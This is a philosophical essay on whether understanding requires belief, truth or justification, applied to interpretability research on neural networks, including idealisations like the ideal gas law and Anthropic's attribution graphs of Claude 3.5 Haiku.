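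Part of the problem remains because Dellsén holds that understanding requires an approximately true explanation. A researcher who says "I understand the refusal through this circuit" therefore implies that her account of the circuit is roughly right, and she cannot sensibly add that she does not believe it is. Without that belief she may still understand the refusal, and a colleague who believes the account may say that she does, but she cannot sincerely claim it herself. Researchers make this claim when they write in a paper that they understand a behaviour.

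Park also objects that she applies a double standard by believing that the model refused while merely accepting the explanation. In Park's example, a scientist reports that 20 of 50 women who took little folic acid during pregnancy had premature babies, compared with 4 of 50 who took more. When the journal's editors ask whether the women are real, the scientist says that he only accepts that they are. The editors would reasonably suspect him of inventing the data. Dellsén mentions Niels Bohr, who explained phenomena with theories he did not believe. But Park (2019), in *Scientific Understanding, Fictional Understanding, and Scientific Progress*, points out that this misses his claim that scientists believe in the phenomena they are explaining.

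The researcher can agree that she has to believe the refusal happened. She can read it in the transcript, while her evidence about the circuit is indirect, so she has good reason to treat the refusal and the circuit differently. Park replies that scientists sometimes explain one unobservable thing by another, such as gravitational waves by the merging of black holes. Even then, their evidence for the waves may be better than their evidence for the merger. His objection therefore supports believing in what one explains, but not in the explanation.

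A more serious objection is that understanding without belief would not be about the world. Park argues that acceptance is a policy, so it can be useful or useless but not true or false, as a belief can. He describes two children who disagree about whether Superman would beat Batman. One says that Batman only needs to carry kryptonite, and the other replies, "I understand," though neither believes any of it. Park later called this fictional understanding, and he thinks that Dellsén's theory turns science into science fiction.

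A claim that someone adopts as a premise is true or false, even though the policy of adopting it is neither. The truth of the researcher's premise, that the circuit detects harmful requests, depends on the network. The claim about kryptonite doesn't accurately describe any real fight, so Dellsén's accuracy requirement is enough to separate science from the children's game.

Dellsén can likewise explain misunderstanding as accepting a badly inaccurate account. Park's example is the Aristotelians, who misunderstood why apples fall because they falsely believed that an apple has the purpose of returning to the centre of the universe. But suppose someone refutes the circuit account next year. A colleague who believed the account would have misunderstood the refusal. Yet it seems harsh to say the same of the researcher, who used the account but wrote in every paper that it might well be wrong.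 If misunderstanding involves belief, Dellsén needs to explain why understanding does not. He could say that people misunderstand something when they don't understand it but believe they do. This is consistent, though it makes understanding and misunderstanding less alike than their names suggest.

Park is partly right about inference. He argues that Bernie cannot infer that he could earn some money by repairing the car, because Bernie has no justification for believing that there is a car outside. The researcher is in a better position than Bernie. Suppose she gives the circuit account a probability of 40 per cent and its main rival 35 per cent, and both imply that the model would comply if she switched off a certain component. Then she can be at least 75 per cent confident that it would comply, although she believes neither account. If only the circuit account implies this, her confidence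 may be as low as 40 per cent, and accepting the account does not raise it. Dellsén already allows for this by basing practical decisions on degrees of confidence, but it means that she cannot safely act on her understanding alone.

The two remaining drawbacks depend largely on the charge about representation. Dellsén holds that science progresses when understanding increases, while Park holds that it progresses when scientists gain knowledge or the means to acquire it. Park cites Ignaz Semmelweis, who rejected five false hypotheses about the high death rate in a Vienna maternity ward before finding that the true cause was material from autopsies. According to Park, Dellsén has to say that Semmelweis made no progress until he found the cause, because the false hypotheses explained nothing. But on the dependency account, Semmelweis understood the deaths better each time he learned that they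 did not depend on some factor. Likewise, if the researcher's circuit account is right, she makes progress by publishing it, whether or not she believes it.

Park says that knowledge is power and that understanding would not be power if Dellsén were right. Dellsén only wants epistemology to focus on understanding alongside knowledge. Even if understanding deserved less attention than that, it would not follow that understanding requires belief.

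### Understanding and defeated evidence

Park thinks that Dellsén implicitly requires justification for understanding when he tells scientists to judge one another's evidence. That does not follow, because the evidence may show whether Bob should adopt the researcher's account without showing whether she understood the refusal. Other defenders of the justification requirement have a better argument, which is that a person loses her understanding once she has evidence that defeats her justification.

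Bernie lacks justification both for his diagnosis and for believing that the car broke down at all, since he has only the con man's word that it did. In a case close to one of Stephen Grimm's, a man who knows that a friend has drugged his coffee hallucinates a glass breaking in his kitchen. By luck, a glass really does break there, and he can explain what physical forces broke it. It would be odd to say that he understands why the glass broke, because he has no good reason to think that a glass broke. The defenders conclude that Bernie does not understand the breakdown either, and that his skill with engines makes this easy to overlook. This is persuasive, but interpretability researchers normally have good evidence that the behaviour they are explaining occurred.

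The defenders therefore also have to show that understanding requires justification for the explanation itself. Alison Hills describes a student who has read about Napoleon's tactical skill and rightly concludes that he was a great leader. Her history teacher, whom she has every reason to trust, irrationally dislikes Napoleon and says he was not. Hills thinks the student still understands why Napoleon was great. The defenders agree that she grasps the connection between his skill and his greatness but deny that this is enough for understanding.

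Their own example, adapted from Khalifa, is a fire investigator who sees signs that a faulty breaker box burned down a house. He knows that a shorted grounding wire can also cause such fires, and that voltmeter readings have often overturned his first impressions. He skips the voltmeter test because he wants to go home. The breaker box did cause the fire, but it seems wrong to say he understands why the house burned down, since from his own point of view he would be right only by luck. Duncan Pritchard similarly holds that a person who understands something must have good grounds that she can find by reflection. This does not mean she must know that she understands, because her grounds may not settle whether the explanation is accurate.

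The defenders explain their verdict by saying that understanding removes surprise, and that something remains surprising if one's explanation is right only by luck. This explanation is not very convincing, and is weaker than the example itself, because a researcher may doubt that the circuit detects harmful requests without being at all puzzled about why the model would refuse if it did.

The fire case also resembles interpretability more closely than Alice's proof does, because the investigator's evidence leaves two causes of the fire open, as a researcher's evidence may leave two circuits open. On Dellsén's account, the investigator understands the fire if he accepts the right explanation and grasps how the fault led to it. Dellsén could suggest that people deny that the investigator understands the fire only because they disapprove of his laziness. But if the voltmeter had been broken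 and the investigator had been unable to run the test, he would still seem not to understand the fire.

Dellsén's argument from the 20 claims at 95 per cent threatens this position. The position's defenders grant that the researcher must be able to combine the claims in her explanation, but they dispute his assumption that justification depends on whether a claim's probability reaches a threshold. Lara Buchak has argued that this assumption fails for purely statistical evidence. For example, a ticket in a fair lottery of 1,000 has a 99.9 per cent chance of losing, yet it is doubtful that its owner is justified in believing outright that it will lose. Kevin McCain and Ted Poston base justification on how well a claim explains things, and Hannes Leitgeb bases it on whether a person's high confidence is stable. On these theories, a person's justified beliefs can be consistent and include everything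 that follows from them.

The lottery shows at most that a high probability is not enough to justify belief, but Dellsén needs only the claim that a very low probability rules out justified belief. Leitgeb's theory does not justify believing all 20 claims either. It requires a probability above one half for everything a person believes, including the whole explanation, so she would have to be more than about 96.6 per cent confident of each claim (0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.50). Theories based on explanation could let her believe all 20, but only by letting her believe something she considers more likely false than true.

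### Whether acceptance already contains belief

People usually have a reason for adopting a policy. A researcher who works from the circuit account presumably believes it is accurate enough for her purpose. If acceptance always includes a belief of this kind, then understanding something through an explanation requires believing something favourable about that explanation.

How much Dellsén would concede by agreeing depends on what the researcher wants the account for. If she wants to predict refusals, she can believe that the account is accurate enough for that without believing that the circuit detects harmful requests. But if she wants to explain why the model refused, Dellsén himself requires the account to be approximately true. Believing that it is accurate enough for this purpose then means believing that it is approximately true, and Carrie lacks that belief.

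Dellsén can reply that his test for acceptance requires only the belief that the account is more probable than its rivals. The defence attorney may not have even this belief, since her job requires her to treat her client as innocent. An opponent could answer that the attorney is trying to win a case, not to understand the crime.

Insa Lawler distinguishes claims that help someone reach an understanding from claims that belong to it, which suggests a compromise. The defenders of justification use this distinction to argue that string theory only helps Carrie to understand, and that her understanding consists of the less abstract claims she comes to believe with justification. They add that she still understands the phenomena at home, although she treats string theory as true only at work. This point is weak, because people still have a policy when they are not applying it. But the compromise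 describes a half-tested circuit rather well. The researcher may believe, with good evidence, that the model stops refusing when she switches off a component, and merely accept an account of what that component detects. On this view, she understands that the refusals depend on the component, but not yet why.

The two sides disagree most about a person who believes nothing favourable about the account. Suppose a manager assigns an engineer to work from the circuit account. She thinks it is hopeless but uses it faithfully, and it happens to be right. Höhl, in *Scientific Understanding*, notes that Dellsén treats understanding as an ability and Khalifa as a kind of knowledge. The engineer has the ability, because she can explain refusals as well as any colleague who believes the account. Khalifa would have to say that she does not understand them, but that she could start to by changing her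 mind about the account, without learning anything new about the network.

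## The case that a false explanation can still give understanding

Dellsén and Khalifa disagree about whether the engineer understands the refusals, but they agree that she would not understand them if her account were badly wrong. Other philosophers reject even this requirement and hold that a person can understand something through a false explanation, including one she knows to be false.

The claim that a false explanation can give understanding goes further than denying that understanding requires belief, and it also provides a new argument for that denial. According to Taylor's *Afactivism about understanding cognition* (2023), Doyle, Egan, Graham and Khalifa argued in 2019 that it can be rational to accept a claim one knows to be false, but never rational to believe it. So if a scientist's understanding can include a claim she knows to be false, it can include something she does not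 believe.

### The ideal gas law

Scientists often put known falsehoods into their explanations on purpose, and philosophers call these falsehoods idealisations. The usual example comes from the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT,

where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. At a fixed temperature the right-hand side stays the same, so halving the volume doubles the pressure. This relation is Boyle's law. Physicists can derive the ideal gas law by treating a gas as a collection of identical particles that do not interact. Real molecules do interact, so the derivation does not describe any actual gas. Yet a student who follows it seems to understand why a blocked bicycle pump gets harder to push. The same particles have less room, so they hit the walls more often.

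The philosopher Catherine Elgin thinks the student does understand, and that the falsehood helps her do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elgin compares such falsehoods to a paint sample in a hardware store. The yellow on the card may differ slightly from the yellow in the tin, but the card still shows the customer what the paint is like, because it has nearly the same colour and draws attention to it. Elgin calls this exemplification. An imaginary gas of non-interacting particles likewise shares with real gases the relation between pressure, volume and temperature, and shows it without the complications.

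Elgin limits which falsehoods can give understanding. On her view, accepting a claim means taking any gap between it and the truth to be negligible, which makes the claim "true enough". She also says that understanding must answer to the facts, and that idealisations are justified by revealing facts that would otherwise be hard to make out. Her view is close to Dellsén's, but he counts an inaccuracy as a loss, while she thinks the inaccuracy itself can contribute to understanding.

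Henk de Regt gives truth a smaller role. He holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory they know how to use, provided that the theory is consistent and its results agree with observation. Knowing how to use a theory includes seeing roughly what follows from it without a full calculation, as the student does with the pump. Understanding therefore depends partly on skill, and de Regt says that one person may understand a phenomenon while another with the same theories and background knowledge does not. A scientific community teaches these skills and can judge whether someone has them, so he does not reduce understanding to a feeling.

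On de Regt's view, Accounts A and B of the exclusive-or network can both give understanding, because a researcher can use either one to get the right values without finding out whether the network "really" counts. This is convenient for interpretability, and it fits Sharkey and colleagues' practical definition, on which understanding a network mostly means being able to predict and control it. But the view makes understanding depend heavily on which tests count as success. Dellsén can say that someone who relies on a successful account that is wrong about the mechanism understands less than she thinks, while de Regt can say so only if the account eventually fails at something.

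### Whether the true parts do the work

Philosophers who keep the truth requirement reply that idealised explanations help people only through the truths in them. Insa Lawler applies her distinction between reaching an understanding and having it, discussed earlier in connection with string theory, to idealisations too. For example, a biological model that explains how crows forage by dropping whelks falsely assumes that crows only fly horizontally. A biologist can use the model to reach the true belief that natural selection favours crows that forage efficiently. Lawler would say that this belief is part of the biologist's understanding and that the claim about horizontal flight only helped her reach it.

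In Michael Strevens's version of the reply, an idealisation is true when interpreted properly. When physicists set the long-range forces between molecules to zero, they are in effect claiming that these forces make no difference to whether Boyle's law approximately holds.

The gas law allows a numerical test of this claim. Van der Waals corrected the ideal gas law partly by subtracting a term for the attraction between molecules, an²/V², where a is a constant for each gas. The ideal pressure is nRT/V. Dividing the first by the second gives attraction's share of the pressure:

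(an²/V²) ÷ (nRT/V) = an/(RTV).

For nitrogen at room temperature and ordinary atmospheric pressure, this share is about 0.2 per cent. Strevens is right about such a gas, because leaving out the attraction hardly changes the result. But V is in the denominator, so compressing the nitrogen to a hundredth of its volume at the same temperature raises the share to about 20 per cent. For the compressed gas, the claim that "these forces make no difference" is false.

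The reply therefore works well for its opponents' favourite example. A physicist can state the truth behind the idealisation and say roughly where it stops being true. Elgin's side could object that the student with the pump has never heard of long-range forces, so she cannot be relying on a belief that they make no difference. But she believes, correctly, that the pressure comes from particles hitting the walls, and that seems to be what she understands.

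Doyle and colleagues set a condition that favours Elgin's side. They say a falsehood can give understanding only if replacing it with a more accurate claim would not improve that understanding. The ordinary gas example meets this condition fairly well, since adding the forces makes the calculation longer without making Boyle's law clearer. They also say that idealised models simplify calculations, show what is irrelevant, explain, and help scientists build new models. But Strevens could accept most of this list, because showing that something is irrelevant shows a truth about it.

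The remaining dispute depends partly on what people are trying to explain. Angela Potochnik, who sides with Elgin, has in mind the detailed behaviour of a particular gas in a container, while Strevens has in mind a more abstract fact, such as that the gas expanded. Long-range forces affect the details of how a gas expands, but they may make no difference to whether it expands.

The physicist could make this translation only because she already had a better theory of gases. She knew what the ideal gas law left out and could estimate how large the omitted effects were. Someone with only the ideal gas law could use it just as successfully at ordinary pressures, but could not say which truth about molecular forces it stood for or when to stop trusting it. Researchers who study a neural network are often in this second person's position.

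### Taylor's argument from disagreement

Both sides of this debate agree about which part of the gas derivation is false. If some physicists thought that gas particles really do not interact while others treated the claim as an idealisation, nobody could use the gas law to show that falsehoods give understanding, or that only truths do. Taylor argues that cognitive science is in this position. Its researchers routinely explain perception and reasoning by saying that the mind or brain represents things, but some philosophers think these representations exist while others regard them as part of an idealised model. Bayesian explanations, which treat thinking as the updating of probabilities, raise the same problem. Most philosophers and scientists agree that these explanations are partly idealised, but they disagree about whether people really represent the probabilities.

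Taylor adds that philosophers should not settle the matter by choosing whichever description suits their theory of understanding. Until there is impartial agreement, he recommends a position he calls *afactivism*, which holds that an explanation in cognitive science gives understanding if and only if people accept it, whether it is true or false. Acceptance must serve a purpose, such as prediction or control, and be rational, which rules out accepting contradictory claims for the same purpose. Two contradictory explanations could still give understanding to different people, even if only one is approximately true.

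Taylor's conclusion is stronger than his argument supports. If nobody can yet tell whether truth matters to understanding in cognitive science, the obvious response is to leave the question open. Taylor instead recommends afactivism, the view that truth doesn't matter. He stresses that this answer is provisional and that he is not calling the other views incorrect. But someone who follows his advice has to say now that scientists understand cognition through the explanations they accept, without having more evidence for this than for the views she has set aside.

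Taylor's premise holds for only part of what researchers say about networks. When they say that a feature represents Texas, they invite the same dispute as people who say that a brain represents something. For example, people could dispute whether h1 in the exclusive-or network literally represents a count or whether "count" is just a handy description. But nobody needs to settle this to agree that h1 is 2 when both inputs are on, or that the network subtracts twice h2. Researchers who simplify a network also know which simplifications they made, because they made them deliberately and can compare the result with the original. A cognitive scientist has no complete record of a brain for such a comparison. So even if Taylor's argument worked, it would apply only to a mechanistic explanation's claims about what features represent.

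### Idealised explanations of AI models

Many methods for explaining AI models fit a simpler system to the original model and explain the model through that system. Critics object that the two work differently, so the explanation only rationalises what the original did. The philosopher Will Fleisher replies that scientific models also work differently from the things they represent. He argues that a simplified system can help people understand an AI model, just as an imaginary gas can help them understand a real one.

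This defence shows that a false explanation of a model may be acceptable, but it does not show which false explanations are. Emily Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone does not make an explanation bad. She therefore asks whether a method's distortions can be part of a successful idealisation, like those in the natural sciences, or whether they deceive the people who rely on the method. Oh and Jin (2026) take a similar view in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. They call an explanation "faithful enough", a phrase they model on Elgin's "true enough", and mean that how closely it must match the model depends on the context in which people use it.

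The gas law suggests how to draw Sullivan's distinction in practice. Physicists know that the particles interact, can show that the interactions make little difference to what they are explaining, and know roughly when that changes. A falsehood is harmless when researchers know this much about it. If they know that something is false but not how much it matters, they should use it with a warning. Falsehoods that deceive people are mostly ones nobody has noticed.

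### Building an attribution graph

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published two papers that explain a model through a deliberately inaccurate copy of it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic was then selling. The method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one piece of the model's output.

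A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its attention layers move information between token positions. The layers of neurons between these attention layers, called MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, process the information at each position. The researchers replace these neurons with features, which are easier to interpret.

They first train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses a few features to imitate what the MLP layers do to their input. A feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Training minimises

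(imitation error) + λ × (penalty for active features),

where the imitation error is the squared difference between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's version, added up over the layers. A larger λ gives fewer active features and usually a worse imitation. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

The researchers then replaced every MLP layer's output with the transcoder's output and left the attention layers unchanged. The result is the *replacement model*. In a test on a smaller research model with 18 layers, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's for 50 per cent of prompts. They used only prompts where the original predicted the right token with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure leaves out the easiest cases.

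A copy that disagrees with the original half the time is not much use for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. They record the original's attention patterns on that prompt (how much each position draws on the others) and the numbers by which it rescales its activations, and hold both fixed. They then add an error term at each layer and position, equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's imitation of it. If one number in the real output is 10 and the features produce 7, the error term is 3.

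The error terms guarantee that the local replacement model matches the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. If the features had produced 2 instead of 7, an error term of 8 would have given the same perfect match. Ameisen and colleagues note that the two models may still use different mechanisms.

The nodes of the attribution graph are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. A feature's total input is the sum of the strengths of its incoming arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the nodes and arrows that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces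 the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. They label the remaining features, largely by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In their graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also includes a shortcut that skips the Texas features. The researchers then tested this account on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, Haiku produced "Sacramento".

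Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including this one. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Which falsehoods in a graph are harmless

Leaving out weak nodes and arrows is the simplification most like ignoring the forces in a gas, because the researchers know what they removed and can estimate how much it mattered. They have less basis for such an estimate with the simplified diagrams in their papers, which leave out more. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams account for, because they had deliberately left out necessary but dull parts, such as features that indicate the prompt is a maths problem.

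The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, which is known to be false, and this is harmless only when attention is not what needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues give a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model completes it with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier appearance of "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting question. Earlier research had already answered it for simpler models, in which attention finds the word that followed "Aunt" the last time. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer to the correct option but did not show how the model knew that option was correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless". Their interventions cannot show how much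 the simplification matters, because these also hold the attention patterns fixed.

The error terms have the right values for the prompt, but the graph falsely treats them as fixed when something earlier in the network changes. In the original model, whatever the features miss depends on the earlier layers, whereas in the graph an error term has arrows going out and none coming in. Researchers can see how much of the explanation is missing, though not what the missing part does. Sometimes nearly all of it is missing. When someone asked Haiku in scrambled spelling to write malware, it refused, but almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. A graph like this fails to explain the refusal, but it would mislead people only if the researchers hid the error terms.

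Wrong labels are more dangerous because they look like right ones. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds two numbers below 100. There are only 10,000 such sums, so they could plot what each feature does on all of them. The plots showed that they had mislabelled several features by relying on ordinary text. For example, they had taken a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 to be a feature for any sum that ends in 5. Nobody can list all the possible inputs for a feature that seems to detect harmful requests, so a similar mistake there could easily go unnoticed.

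The same study shows that one result fitting an explanation can be misleading. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36 + 59, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. This fits the explanation that the model added the 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. If so, suppressing the features for the 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers warn against reading much into such numbers.

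The most serious falsehoods would be wrong claims about how the features work together. A transcoder could imitate the model perfectly on its training data while using a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that something like this happens with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". When they gave each layer a separate transcoder, the graph contained a long chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened one another. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to a single step. Its graph is easier to read, but if the original model contains the chain, the graph is wrong about the mechanism.

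Researchers measured part of this problem by making the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. Over further layers, the two models diverged considerably. The largest transcoders imitated the activations best but did slightly worse on this test. This is awkward for a view like de Regt's, because improving the imitation did not make the graph a better guide to the mechanism. He could answer that predicting the effects of changes is also an important kind of success, but each such test he adds brings his standard closer to approximate truth about the mechanism.

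Ameisen and colleagues also compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. The correlation over 20 prompts was 0.72, which suggests that the graphs contain a good deal of truth. However, their interventions make some of the direct effects in a graph almost certain to appear, so the real test is whether the later effects appear too, especially on the output. The researchers often had to push features well below zero to change the output, and they usually chose the layers where the effect was strongest. They conclude that their descriptions may be accurate only at a very coarse level.

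The Dallas graph is accurate at that level. Haiku answered "Sacramento" after the swap, which is good evidence that its answer depends on a representation of the state, and this could be true even if many of the individual arrows are wrong. Here the defenders of truth seem to be right, since the researcher understands the part that the experiment supports. But she needed the whole graph to think of the experiment, and she could accept it at that stage without believing it, when she could not yet tell which parts were true. If she then explains the answer by the exact path through the features, she cannot yet call that explanation true enough by Elgin's standard, because she does not know how far it is from the truth.

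## The case for withholding belief about a network's mechanism

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that a scientist can use a theory and explain things with it while staying agnostic about everything in it that people cannot observe. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Haiku's Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". Many researchers would then believe that Haiku represents the state as a step toward naming the capital. Van Fraassen would say they can do all their scientific work without that belief.

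Dellsén claims that accepting an explanation is enough for understanding. Van Fraassen claims that acceptance is enough for science, but for him accepting a theory includes believing something about it.

### Constructive empiricism

According to van Fraassen's *constructive empiricism*, science aims at theories that are *empirically adequate*, meaning that all their claims about observable things and events are true. Scientific realists think science aims at theories that are also true about things nobody can observe, such as electrons.

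Van Fraassen still reads theories literally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains that, on a literal reading, a theory's claims are true or false, and nobody may interpret away its implication that something exists. So Account A's claim that the exclusive-or network counts its active inputs is true or false. A researcher may leave open whether it is true, but she may not treat "counts" as just a convenient way of talking.

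In his exact definition, a theory is a family of models, each a way the world could be if the theory were true. A theory is empirically adequate if at least one of these models fits all the observable phenomena. For example, astronomers see a planet move relative to the Earth, which is itself moving. Newton's theory represents this apparent motion as the difference between two true motions, neither of which anyone can observe directly. Someone can believe that the apparent motions fit the theory without believing its account of the true ones.

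For van Fraassen, an empirically adequate theory must fit all observable phenomena, including those that nobody ever observes. Hricko, in *How to understand empirical adequacy as an aim of science*, argues that this is too much to ask and that a theory need only fit whatever people observe at some time, past, present or future. Most of a commercial language model's conversations go unread, so an account of the model could fit every transcript that anyone ever reads and fail on the rest. Hricko would still count that account as adequate, but van Fraassen would not. A company worried about harm to its users needs van Fraassen's standard.

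For van Fraassen, accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing oneself to working with it, in the hope that it will also account for new phenomena. This usually takes more evidence than acceptance in Dellsén's sense, which can be reasonable for an account with a probability of only 40 per cent, but it also lets a researcher infer more. Park objected that nobody could infer anything about the world from claims she merely accepts. But a researcher who accepts a circuit account of refusals in van Fraassen's sense believes what it implies about the model's observable behaviour. If it implies that the model will comply when she switches off a certain component, she believes that and can act on it.

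Richard Healey has objected that scientists accept many theories that they know to be wrong about some observable phenomena. Most mechanistic explanations are theories of this kind. Defenders of van Fraassen answer that acceptance comes in degrees, so someone can largely accept a theory if she believes that it fits most of the phenomena.

Constructive empiricism is a view about what science aims at, and it allows people to believe more than that aim requires. Van Fraassen thinks science doesn't require anyone to believe in electrons, but he doesn't think it is irrational to do so.

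### Why a good explanation may not deserve belief

Realists often say they believe a theory because it explains the phenomena so well. Van Fraassen calls explanatory power a *pragmatic virtue*, meaning a reason to use a theory but not a reason to think it is true.

He first points out that false theories can explain. Newton's theory of gravitation explains the tides and Bohr's theory of the atom explained the spectrum of hydrogen, although physicists no longer think either theory is true. Strevens could attribute these explanations to the parts of the theories that are right but, as with the ideal gas law, physicists could identify those parts only once they had a better theory.

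Van Fraassen's second argument is that an explanation answers a question, and what counts as a good answer depends on what the person asking wants to know. If she asks why Haiku said "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", the answer is the Texas features. If she asks why it said "Austin" rather than "Texas", the answer is the features for naming a capital. The graph is the same in both cases, so how well it answers her question depends partly on her interests, which are not evidence about what happens inside Haiku. *Explanation from Specification* (Naik and Turán, 2020) builds on this idea by having users of a machine learning system specify what kind of explanation they want.

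Believing that a theory is true is also riskier than believing that it is adequate, because a true theory must be adequate but an adequate one may be false. Accounts A and B both fit every row of the exclusive-or table, so a researcher can be certain that Account A fits the table while giving it only a 40 per cent chance of being true. Finding Account A the better explanation doesn't by itself raise that chance. All the explanations she has thought of may also be false, including the best one.

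People also overrate simplicity when they judge explanations. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo asked people whether one disease or a combination of two had caused a patient's symptoms. Most preferred the single disease until she told them that the combination was ten times as common. Simplicity may still be a sign of truth, but this result is a good reason to be wary of a simple circuit diagram.

Gideon Rosen turned this caution against van Fraassen. A researcher's evidence fits the claim that her account is adequate to all observable phenomena, but it fits the weaker claim that the account is adequate to everything observed so far equally well. If she should prefer the less risky belief, she should apparently believe only the weaker claim. Bradley Monton and van Fraassen reply that scientists who aimed only to fit past observations would have no reason to run new experiments. This explains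 why scientists aim for more than that, but it gives the researcher no evidence about the transcripts nobody has read. The draft chapter *Constructive Empiricism* (2023) concludes that the view rests on scepticism about learning from experience at all. Few interpretability researchers are that sceptical. If they think a thousand transcripts can support a claim about the unread ones, they need some other reason to deny that experiments can support a claim about a feature.

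### A theory made of boxes

Müller, Toborek and colleagues ask in *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI* what a scientific theory of a classifier would look like if van Fraassen were right. They turn his concepts of empirical adequacy and acceptance into three criteria. The theory must agree with the classifier on every observation made so far, and it must predict the classifier's answers to new inputs well enough for the user's purpose. There must also be an algorithm that can revise the theory when a new observation contradicts it.

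Their own algorithm, the Constructive Box Theorizer or CoBoT, builds such a theory out of boxes. They tried it on a small neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes using seven measurements. A box is a rule that if certain measurements fall within certain ranges, the network gives a certain answer. CoBoT takes one abalone at a time:

1. It records the class that the network assigns to the abalone.
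2. It runs a *local explainer*, a method that scores how much each measurement contributed to this answer, and keeps the highest-scoring measurements, for example the top two.
3. It looks for a box that uses the same measurements and contains the abalone. If the box has the right class, nothing changes.
4. If the box has the wrong class, CoBoT breaks it up into the separate observations inside it. If there is no box, it makes a new one that contains only this abalone.
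5. It then merges neighbouring boxes of the same class wherever the merged box would not overlap another.

After 1,671 abalone and 328 revisions, the theory had 72 boxes. Müller and colleagues tested it on new abalone. In 87 per cent of cases the abalone was in a box with the same class the network gave it, in 2 per cent it was in a box with a different class, and in 11 per cent it was in no box. The network classified only 64 per cent of abalone correctly, and a good theory of the network has to reproduce its mistakes.

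A single wrong box makes this theory inadequate by van Fraassen's definition. CoBoT can repair the box, but only after someone finds the error. Even the 87 per cent is not quite an independent prediction, because the researchers had to run the local explainer on the network to know which boxes to consult.

The choice of local explainer shows most clearly what withholding belief involves. The 72 boxes came from an explainer called Integrated Gradients, which picked out 18 different combinations of one or two measurements. With another, LIME, the researchers got 74 boxes and only six combinations. Both theories fit all the observations they were built from, but at least 12 of the combinations in the first do not appear in the second. Müller and colleagues say that users should choose whichever explainer is most practical, which is sensible if the boxes are a tool for predicting the network.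 But they also say they use a local explainer to keep the boxes close to the network's actual reasoning. If nobody can observe that reasoning, as they believe, they cannot know whether either explainer does this.

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, a later paper by Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), proposes that such a theory should accompany a classifier for as long as people use it, with documentation that lets auditors check how the theory was built and revised. The theory has to fit all available observations but guarantees nothing about unobserved behaviour, which is less than even Hricko asks. Müller and colleagues do not claim that its rules are the ones the classifier really follows. This protects auditors from overconfidence but limits what they can learn. The rules show how the classifier's answers depend on its inputs, which on Dellsén's account is some understanding of its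 behaviour, but they name no internal parts and so cannot explain how the classifier arrives at those answers.

### Whether anything in a network is unobservable

Müller and colleagues call a classifier's true reasoning unobservable because a black box is opaque by definition. But their abalone network is a black box only because they chose to treat it as one. They trained it themselves, with four hidden layers of 32 neurons each, so about 3,500 numbers determine everything it does, and anyone with the file can print them.

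This suggests an objection to withholding belief about any network. A theory of electrons can be adequate, meaning right about everything observable, and still be false about things nobody can observe. A network seems to have no such hidden part. If researchers can read every weight and activation, an adequate theory of the network is also true, and someone who accepts it as adequate has no further claim to withhold belief from. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare researchers in this position to a physicist who could see subatomic particles with the naked eye.

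The best reply is that a mechanistic explanation goes beyond what the readings show. Anyone can check that h1 − h2 in the exclusive-or network always has the same value as OR, but the claim that it *represents* OR is an inference. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that being able to tell from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse shows that the layer contains information about refusal, not that the model represents refusal there. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that researchers have to posit features because they cannot observe them directly.

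How far this reply works depends on what "represents" means. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, and h1 − h2 meets all of them:

- *Information.* The activations must carry information about the property. Here h1 − h2 equals OR in every row.
- *Use.* The network must use this information. If a researcher holds h1 − h2 at 0 and leaves h2 alone, the output is wrong in three of the four rows.
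- *Misrepresentation.* It must be possible to make the activations misrepresent the property. If both inputs are off and she raises h1 − h2 to 1, the network outputs 1, as though one input were on.

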